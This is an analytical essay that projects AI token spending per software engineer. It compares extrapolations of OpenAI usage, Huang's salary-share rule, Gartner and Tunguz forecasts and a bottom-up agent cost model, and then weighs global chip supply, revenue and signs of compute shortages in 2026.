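Extrapolating future spending requires only a starting point and a doubling time. Emberson found that usage by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month, and the median was $600 a day in mid-August 2026. Twelve doublings would bring it to about $2.5 million a day in August 2027. At that rate, spending over a year of working days would exceed $600 million.

OpenAI couldn't supply that much. If it earns a 50% margin at API prices, providing $2.5 million of inference a day to one researcher would cost it about $1.2 million. Its whole 2026 compute budget, about $50 billion, would cover 110 such researchers for the year, with nothing left for training or customers. The OpenClaw team's agents cost $435 a day each, and at that rate $2.5 million a day would pay for more than 5,600 agents per researcher.

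Growth therefore has to slow down, and the forecast depends mostly on when. Suppose usage doubles every month up to some date and then grows 4.6× a year, as fast as the world's capacity to run agents grew over the past year:

| Monthly doubling ends | Median usage in mid-August 2027 |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2026 | $8,600 a day |
| Mid-December 2026 | $27,000 |
| Mid-February 2027 | $82,000 |
| Mid-August 2027 | $2.5 million |

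Moving the slowdown from October to February raises the result almost tenfold. The growth rate after the slowdown matters much less. Lowering it from 4.6× to 2.6× a year reduces the October result from $8,600 to $5,300 a day. The projection therefore depends mainly on the date of the slowdown, which forecasters can't infer from the past growth rate.

Growth in the median OpenAI user's usage could slow around early December 2026. By then, after about three and a half doublings, the median would reach the 90th percentile user's mid-August level, which was above $7,000 a day. Growth should slow at that point if the median has been rising mainly because typical researchers are adopting the habits of the heaviest users, unless the heaviest users keep increasing their own usage just as fast.

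The growth has also been uneven. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, the median was only $14 a day in late March. Willison describes OpenAI's chart as staying at $150 to $165 into July before climbing steeply. A trend fitted to early summer would have predicted almost no growth, while one fitted to late July and August would have predicted doubling in well under a month. If new models or tools cause the jumps, their release dates may predict future usage better than any smooth curve.

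### Taking a share of salary

Jensen Huang's rule is that an engineer's tokens should cost half as much as the engineer. Huang presented it as a goal, though it is often repeated as a forecast. He gave two versions at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes one, in which he imagines a future where every Nvidia engineer gets an annual token budget of "probably half" of base pay, on top of that pay, to be "amplified 10 times".

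The better-known version comes from the All-In podcast. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* reports that Huang called it a "thought experiment" about a developer or AI researcher paid $500,000 a year. He would be "deeply alarmed" if that person used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Half of pay is a minimum on the podcast and a budget in the other version, and neither version includes a date for reaching that level.

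Nvidia itself may not follow the rule yet. According to R&D World, when someone asked whether the company was spending around $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, Huang answered, "We're trying to." That sum equals $250,000 for each of 8,000 engineers.

Huang has an interest in high token budgets because he sells chips. Fortune reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue was $62.3 billion, up 75% from a year earlier. The tenfold gain also doesn't explain why the token budget should be half the engineer's pay. If tokens multiplied the output of a $500,000 engineer by ten, the extra output would be worth $4.5 million a year at the engineer's own pay, and a budget of $250,000 might be much too small.

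Projecting spending as a fixed share of salary assumes that it grows only as fast as wages, however cheap tokens become. This implies a price elasticity of exactly one, which is a reasonable middle assumption, but the share itself still has to be estimated. Half of a typical US engineer's pay of $192,000 a year would be $8,000 a month. Only about the top 1% of firms in Ramp's payment records spent close to that per employee in June. By contrast, the median OpenAI researcher's spending rose from $600 to $2,400 a day between August and October, passing Huang's minimum of $1,000 per working day.

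### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In June 2026 the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It attributes this mainly to developers using more tokens and sellers replacing flat fees per user with charges based on usage. Gartner also expects light users to become regular ones, and AI companies to raise prices to recover their infrastructure spending. It blames some of the cost on poor management, such as agents that run with too little control or reread more text than they need.

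Gartner's announcement doesn't give a salary, current level of spending, growth rate or method. It also doesn't specify a country, or whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. Gartner advises companies on controlling such costs, and the announcement recommends token limits and regular reviews of usage. If companies followed this advice, the forecast would be less likely to come true.

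The missing starting point matters because current bills differ so much. In ITPro's *Surging AI costs could exceed developer salaries by 2028*, the Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi puts many organisations at $200 to $500 per developer per month, but some clients' heaviest users at more than $2,500. The table shows the growth needed to reach $16,000 a month, the pay of a typical US software engineer, from several starting points in June 2026:

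| Starting point | Per month | Total growth needed | Per year, to reach it by January 2028 | Per year, to reach it by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm in Ramp's data, per employee | $11 | 1,400× | 125× | 18× |
| Many Gartner clients, low end | $200 | 80× | 19× | 5.8× |
| Many Gartner clients, high end | $500 | 32× | 10× | 4.0× |
| Heaviest users at some clients | $2,500 | 6.4× | 3.4× | 2.1× |
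| Top 1% of firms in Ramp's data, per employee | $7,500 | 2.1× | 1.7× | 1.4× |

Spending at Ramp's top 1% was growing 14.1% a month, or almost fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach $16,000 around December 2026. If companies now spending $500 grew as fast, they would reach that level in about September 2028, and those spending $200 would reach it in the spring of 2029. The forecast is therefore plausible for companies that already use agents heavily, but for most others it requires more than two years of growth at the top 1%'s mid-2026 rate.

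The end of flat fees could account for some of the increase. An engineer whose $200 monthly subscription covers usage worth $1,000 at API prices would see the bill rise fivefold, but it would have to rise another 16-fold to match the engineer's pay.

The price increases that Gartner expects are less certain, because list prices moved both up and down in 2026. If prices stay level, nearly all the remaining growth has to come from more tokens.

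The forecast average could also be right even if most developers spend far less. If nine tenths of developers still spent $500 a month on AI in 2028, the other tenth would have to spend about $155,000 a month each to bring the average to $16,000. At API prices, the 90th percentile researcher at OpenAI used only slightly less than that in August. But a company that spends as much on AI as on its engineers would break even only if their output doubled, and the largest gains in field studies so far are around 50%.

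### Catching up with the leaders

Another method uses today's heaviest users to project how everyone else will use AI. A study of Codex by OpenAI and three universities makes a similar comparison, using OpenAI's staff to show how people might work when obstacles such as cost, access and training matter less. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), OpenAI's employees produced 99.8% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT, compared with 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individuals. These figures are a better guide to the kinds of work people could give to agents than to future budgets, because cost limits other employers more than it limits OpenAI.

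Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, uses this method to set out three scenarios for AI spending per engineer up to 2029. All three begin at about $90,000 a year, 40% of the $224,000 that a senior engineer costs including benefits. Tunguz assumes that pay rises 5% a year and chooses a path for AI spending as a percentage of it:

| Year | Low ("Bear") | Middle ("Base") | High ("Bull") |
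|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90,000 (40%) | $90,000 (40%) | $90,000 (40%) |
| 2027 | $106,000 (45%) | $164,000 (70%) | $258,000 (110%) |
| 2028 | $118,000 (48%) | $259,000 (105%) | $444,000 (180%) |
| 2029 | $106,000 (41%) | $363,000 (140%) | $596,000 (230%) |

In the low scenario, cheaper tokens, open models and rationing hold spending down. In the high scenario, the best models stay expensive, agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and companies feel they have to match their competitors. Tunguz doesn't calculate the percentages from these factors.

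The starting figure comes from Ramp's top 1% of firms, which spent $7,449 per employee per month. Tunguz treats this as spending per engineer. If engineers made up half the staff at those firms and did all the AI spending, the figure per engineer would be about $179,000 a year, or 80% of pay, and spending would already be more than a year ahead of the middle scenario. Tunguz's figure could also be too high, because some of that spending may go on serving the firms' customers.

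Tunguz's scenarios start from the top 1%, although he presents them as showing how close the rest of the market will get to the leaders. The median firm spent $137 per employee in a year and would have to spend more than 4,000 times as much to reach $596,000.

The high scenario ends at 230% of pay because, according to a Goldman Sachs report that Tunguz cites, companies like Anthropic spend about 2.3 times as much on compute as on staff. Most of that compute trains models or serves customers, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much AI Anthropic's own engineers use.

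Tunguz's check on the ratio doesn't support it either. Dividing Anthropic's $10 billion of compute by its 5,000 employees gives $2 million each, which is four times the $500,000 that Tunguz assumes they earn, not 2.3 times. The $10 billion is also supposed to cover all of 2026, but Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly that much in the third quarter alone. At that rate, its compute would cost about $8 million per employee per year, or 16 times their pay. A target based on this ratio would have risen several-fold within months, even if engineers had used no more tokens.

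The low scenario has a similar weakness. Tunguz supports it by saying that token prices fall tenfold every year, but in the example, the price of GPT-4-class input fell from $30 per million tokens in March 2023 to under $3 in 2026. That is a tenfold fall over about three years, or around 2.2× a year.

Tunguz's high scenario isn't extreme by the standards of late 2026. Its 2029 figure of $596,000 is about what October's median of $2,400 a day at OpenAI comes to over 250 working days. Spending in the scenario grows only 1.9× a year, while spending at Ramp's top firms was growing almost fivefold. At that pace, $90,000 would become about $440,000 within a year, which the high scenario doesn't reach until 2028. Tunguz's range includes neither a continuation of the recent growth nor a collapse in spending.

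### Building up from agents and tokens

A bottom-up projection multiplies separate estimates of how an engineer will use AI:

spending per day = agents × hours per agent × tokens per hour × price per token

An agent here means one running session of a model, the definition Li and Bye also use. The OpenClaw team's bill supplies two of the inputs. Tom's Hardware reports that roughly 100 agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days, at a cost of $1,305,089. If the agents ran day and night, they ran for 72,000 agent-hours in total, and each made about 106 requests and used 8.4 million tokens per hour. At the average price of $2.16 per million tokens, each agent cost about $18 per hour.

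Suppose that by the autumn of 2027 an engineer at an ordinary software company works much as OpenAI's researchers did a year earlier, with four agents that each run for eight hours a day. If tokens per hour and the price stay the same, the engineer's AI use costs

4 × 8 × 8.4 × $2.16 = $580 per working day

or about $145,000 a year. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values:

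| Input | Low | Central | High | Daily spending, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per engineer | 1 | 4 | 33 | $145 to $4,800 |
| Hours per agent per day | 6 | 8 | 24 | $435 to $1,740 |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 2.7 million | 8.4 million | 15 million | $190 to $1,040 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.17 | $2.16 | $3.20 | $45 to $860 |

The figure of one agent per engineer is roughly what OpenAI's research organisation had around the start of June, and the figure of 33 is what each member of the OpenClaw team had. The low figure for hours comes from OpenAI's August average of 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours, divided among four agents. The low figure for tokens assumes 106 requests an hour of the size Epoch AI considers typical for coding. The high figure uses the median request in recorded Claude Code sessions, which had 142,000 input tokens.

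The high price is what a typical coding request costs with Claude Fable 5.2. The low price assumes that the engineer keeps using models with today's level of capability as they get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. That estimate is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of a fixed level of programming work may be falling at a different rate.

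If each input's range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the inputs vary independently, the number of agents accounts for about 48% of the variance in projected spending, price for 34%, tokens per hour for 11% and hours for 7%. Better data on how many hours agents run would therefore barely narrow the projection. The combined 90% interval runs from about $26 to $4,100 a day, with a midpoint of $320.

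In practice, the inputs aren't independent. When tokens get cheaper, engineers can afford to run more agents, which offsets some of the saving. Longer requests use more tokens, but most of the added text is usually cached, which lowers the average price per token. Both effects make very high and very low bills less likely than they would be if the inputs were independent.

The central case may still be too low. Dividing OpenAI's median daily usage by its average agent running time gives about $24 per agent-hour in August and $53 in October. These rates are rough, because a few heavy users can raise the average running time without changing the median. At $53 an hour, the same four agents would cost about $1,700 a day.

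Since the number of agents matters most, the projection depends heavily on how much attention each one needs. If an engineer can spend six hours a day directing agents that run for eight hours each, four agents would each get about 11 minutes of attention per hour of running time, while 33 would each get less than a minute and a half. OpenAI found that, in the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

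How much help agents need also varies by type of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. An engineer who mostly monitors running systems could therefore use far more agents than one who writes difficult code. The number of agents running at once could also keep rising even if engineers have no more time to supervise them, because agents can start subagents, which engineers may not have to direct themselves. OpenAI's counts include these subagents.

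## Whether the supply of chips can meet the projected demand

Most projections put future AI spending at $100,000 or more per engineer per year, but they cover one engineer at a time. Total spending across all the world's engineers is limited by how many tokens chips can produce and how much money employers have.

### Demand from software engineers

Epoch AI made a rough estimate of token demand in May 2026, based on software engineers because they use AI most intensively. There are about 30 million of them worldwide, though estimates range from 20 to 50 million. In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI daily. That gives about 14 million daily users, and

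world demand = daily users × output tokens per user per day ÷ 86,400 seconds

Epoch AI assumed that all of these engineers use AI as heavily as Meta's staff do on average, or as heavily as Apple's $300 daily cap allows. The table also shows what that use would cost if it continued every day of the year.

| Use per engineer | Output tokens per day | World demand per second | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
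| Meta's average, at Kimi K2.6's prices | 1 million | 160 million | $62 billion |
| Meta's average, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices | 1 million | 160 million | $310 billion |
| $300 a day, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices | 5 million | 820 million | $1.5 trillion |
| $300 a day, at Kimi K2.6's prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Epoch AI's rounded range is 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of the range is hard to believe because it assumes that engineers typically spend up to a cap, all of it on a cheap model.

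The newest Nvidia chips could produce about 6 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025 if each request had 25,000 input tokens. Demand would take between 3% and 70% of that capacity. Epoch AI adds that meeting all the potential demand would be difficult if requests had 128,000 input tokens, because capacity would then be only 500 million output tokens per second.

That comparison makes a shortage look closer than it is. The estimate of 1 million output tokens per day at Meta is based on 25 input tokens per output token. If Meta's requests had 128 input tokens per output token, its 60 trillion tokens a month would include about a fifth as much output. World demand at Meta's level of use would then be about 30 million output tokens per second, or 6% of the lower capacity.

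Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The survey is from mid-2025, and if 80% of engineers now use AI daily, demand is 1.7 times as high. The estimate also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer. And it spreads use evenly over 24 hours, although people use AI most while they are awake. If all the use fell within 12 hours, demand during those hours would be twice the average.

### How fast token use is growing

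Counts of tokens that providers process give a second estimate. Google said in the spring of 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including input. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Even with 128,000-token prompts, the newest Nvidia chips could process about 65 billion input and output tokens per second, so the world was using less than a tenth of that capacity. But Epoch AI found that both counts were growing about 10× a year.

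Google's growth has since slowed. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens per minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, or about 4.5×. Traffic grew 40% in the latest quarter, equivalent to 3.8× a year.

API traffic excludes Google's own products, but growth in the company's total token use seems to have slowed too. The Decoder reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens per month in October 2025. The following spring, Google announced 1.2 billion per second, or about 3.2 quadrillion per month. That is 2.4 times as much after roughly seven months, which is also about 4.5× a year.

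Demand for the leading coding models has probably grown faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a pace of about 7× a year between January and August 2026. Their token volume may have grown even faster, because companies were paying less per token on average.

None of these rates directly measures how fast the need for chips is growing. The Decoder objects that Google's token totals reflect computing effort more than practical use. They also measure computing effort poorly, because a token in a search summary from a small model counts the same as one from a large coding model. A provider that moves its users to smaller models can process many more tokens with the same chips.

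Prices were also falling while token use grew. Predicting whether chips will run short at today's prices requires knowing how fast demand would grow if prices stayed constant. Zhang and colleagues found that quality-adjusted prices fell 71% a year, which would by itself multiply use by 3.4 if the price elasticity were one. If use grew 10×, other causes would then account for a factor of only about 2.9, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of supply growth.

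Efficiency affects both supply and demand. If a small model can do work that used to need a large one, the same chips can serve more requests. But better models of a given size are also useful for more tasks, so people make more requests.

### The race between demand and supply

If demand grows faster than supply, the time until a surplus runs out is

months = 12 × ln(surplus) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

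where the surplus is supply divided by demand at the start. A fivefold surplus is near the middle of the range that Epoch AI's figures imply for requests with 25,000 input tokens. With demand growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, it lasts 12 × 1.61 ÷ 1.08, or about 18 months. At the 4.6× that Li measured for agents, it lasts 25 months. The table adds the slower rates of demand growth and the 2.6× growth in ordinary computing capacity:

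| Growth in demand | Supply grows 2.6× | Supply grows 3.4× | Supply grows 4.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 14 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 7× a year | 20 months | 27 months | 46 months |
| 4.5× a year | 35 months | 69 months | never |

The starting surplus is just as uncertain as the growth rates. If demand grows 10× a year and supply grows 3.4×, the surplus would last less than five months if supply starts at 1.5 times demand, and more than three years if it starts at 30 times demand. Counting from the end of 2025, the shortage could have begun in May 2026 or might not begin until early 2029.

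Supply could also grow faster if companies invested more. In the long run, inference capacity grows at the same rate as additions to it:

capacity growth = capex growth × growth in computing per dollar × growth in inference per unit of computing

Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, faster than the longer-term rate of about 30%. Combined with capex growth of 70% a year, this would make the amount of computing added each year grow 2.5× annually, which matches the measured rate. If each unit of computing also became almost 1.8 times as productive for agents every year, as it did over the past year, capacity would grow about 4.5× a year, enough to keep up with growth like Google's. Without that productivity gain, capex would have to triple each year.

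The rate has varied widely around its 49% average. Computing per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so growth could slow again between chip generations.

### Whether the money adds up

If 14 million engineers each used $100,000 of AI a year, the total would be $1.4 trillion, more than 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August was $105 billion, about a thirteenth of that. Even if all of that revenue had come from these engineers, it would have been only $7,500 each.

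Revenue could reach $1.4 trillion around the end of 2027 if it kept growing 7× a year, or a year later if it grew 3× a year, but neither rate is safe to extrapolate that far. At $600,000 per engineer, near the top of the usual projections, total spending would be $8.4 trillion. The two companies' August revenue would cover spending on about 175,000 engineers at that level, or about 1 million at $100,000, if the companies had no other customers.

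If sellers keep half of their revenue as gross margin, $1.4 trillion of sales would pay for $700 billion of computing. OpenAI is paying roughly $13,000 to $16,000 per H100e for a year's use in 2026. At that price, $700 billion would buy a year's use of 44 to 54 million H100e. The world's stock should reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, so nearly every AI chip would have to serve software engineers.

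By the end of 2027, the same use would take between a third and two fifths of the projected stock of 137 million H100e. The supply could in principle meet that demand, but developers would also need chips for research and for all their other customers. The conversion assumes that the price of using an H100e for a year stays the same and that agents get no more work out of each H100e.

Sales of $1.4 trillion would be enough to support current investment plans. The five largest hyperscalers will invest about $820 billion in 2026, some of it outside AI. A year's revenue doesn't have to cover a year's capital spending, because chips last several years. If companies spread the cost over four years, $1 trillion of spending adds $250 billion to their annual costs. But if they spend $1 trillion every year, the annual cost reaches $1 trillion by the fourth year, not counting electricity, staff or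 profit.

Current revenue supports much less. The two developers are spending about $90 billion a year on compute, only slightly less than their combined revenue. That total includes Epoch AI's annualised figure of close to $40 billion for Anthropic.

Cloud companies are growing quickly too. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 103% in the following quarter, to $30.7 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion. But Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Cloud revenue can't simply be added to AI developers' revenue, because developers such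 as Anthropic are customers of the cloud companies.

Employers' budgets set another limit. Spending $100,000 on AI for an engineer who costs $300,000 breaks even if output rises by a third, a gain within the range found in field studies. For an engineer who costs $50,000, output would have to triple. Most of the world's engineers cost much less than $300,000, so average spending of $100,000 across all 14 million is unlikely unless AI becomes far more useful.

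Spending concentrated among fewer engineers is more plausible. If 2 million engineers each used $100,000 of inference a year and 12 million each used $200 a month, the total would be about $230 billion a year, a little over twice OpenAI and Anthropic's August revenue.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

Some providers ran short of capacity well before the world's total demand could have used up all the chips. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster during peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at quieter times. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code had said the company had lowered a default setting for the model's thinking.

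OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as Codex reached 4 million developers a week. This is weaker evidence of a shortage, since a company may close a product for other reasons.

One company can run short of chips even when there is a surplus worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used at most about half of it for inference. Their customers therefore had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, not counting what cloud companies used to sell the same models.

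A tenth of the 6 billion tokens per second would be 600 million for a model like Kimi K2.6, or 150 million for one that needs four times as much compute per token. Epoch AI's low estimate of engineers' demand is slightly higher than that. Epoch AI says much of the remaining compute probably serves smaller developers, open models, and systems for images, biology, robotics or recommendations.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that providers can't forecast exactly how much capacity they will need, and that building too much is very expensive. Their suppliers are cautious for the same reason. A chip factory must sell most of its output to survive, so its owner won't expand a hundredfold just because one AI company asks.

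The evidence on whether the shortage eased by late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the model it replaced. Companies with far too little capacity would be unlikely to lower prices like this. Anthropic also rented additional data centres.

Other signs suggest that chips are still scarce. Chip rental prices rose again in the autumn, Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, and Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute. Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for chips was still outstripping supply. Rijo reports that from 9 October Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model, and then offered consumers the new Gemini 4 Argon only on paid plans. Google gave no reason for the change to free accounts, so it may have wanted to gain subscribers rather than to free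 up capacity. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's peak-hour limits are still in force.

### How a gap would close

If demand for tokens at current prices exceeds what the chips can produce, demand has to fall, most simply through a higher price. Suppose buyers want twice as many tokens as providers can supply. With a price elasticity of one, the price has to double. With an elasticity of 0.7, it has to rise to 2.7 times its current level, and with 1.3, to 1.7 times. A shortage can therefore raise spending per engineer even if engineers don't use any more AI.

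Heim expects prices to balance supply and demand eventually, but thought in the spring that providers preferred usage limits so that everyone could keep using their products. Limits mostly affect flat-rate subscribers, since buyers who pay by the token already have a reason to use less. Limits restrict valuable and trivial work alike, whereas a higher price mainly discourages the work that buyers value least.

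Smaller models can relieve a shortage without reducing the number of tokens. If a small model needs a tenth as much computing per token, moving 56% of tokens to it halves the total computing needed. Providers can do this by changing the default model or by routing easy questions automatically, as ChatGPT does. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest serve the most productive uses, such as coding.

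Switching to a cheaper model may reduce quality only modestly. In May, GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, and Kimi K2.6 scored 8 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index. The best score on that index has been rising 14 points a year, so a user who switched to Kimi K2.6 would have lost about seven months of progress. That loss could still be too large for difficult programming.

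Employers' spending caps reduce demand before higher prices or providers' limits have to. If every company applied Uber's cap of $1,500 a month, 14 million engineers could use at most about $250 billion of AI a year, less than a fifth of the $1.4 trillion.
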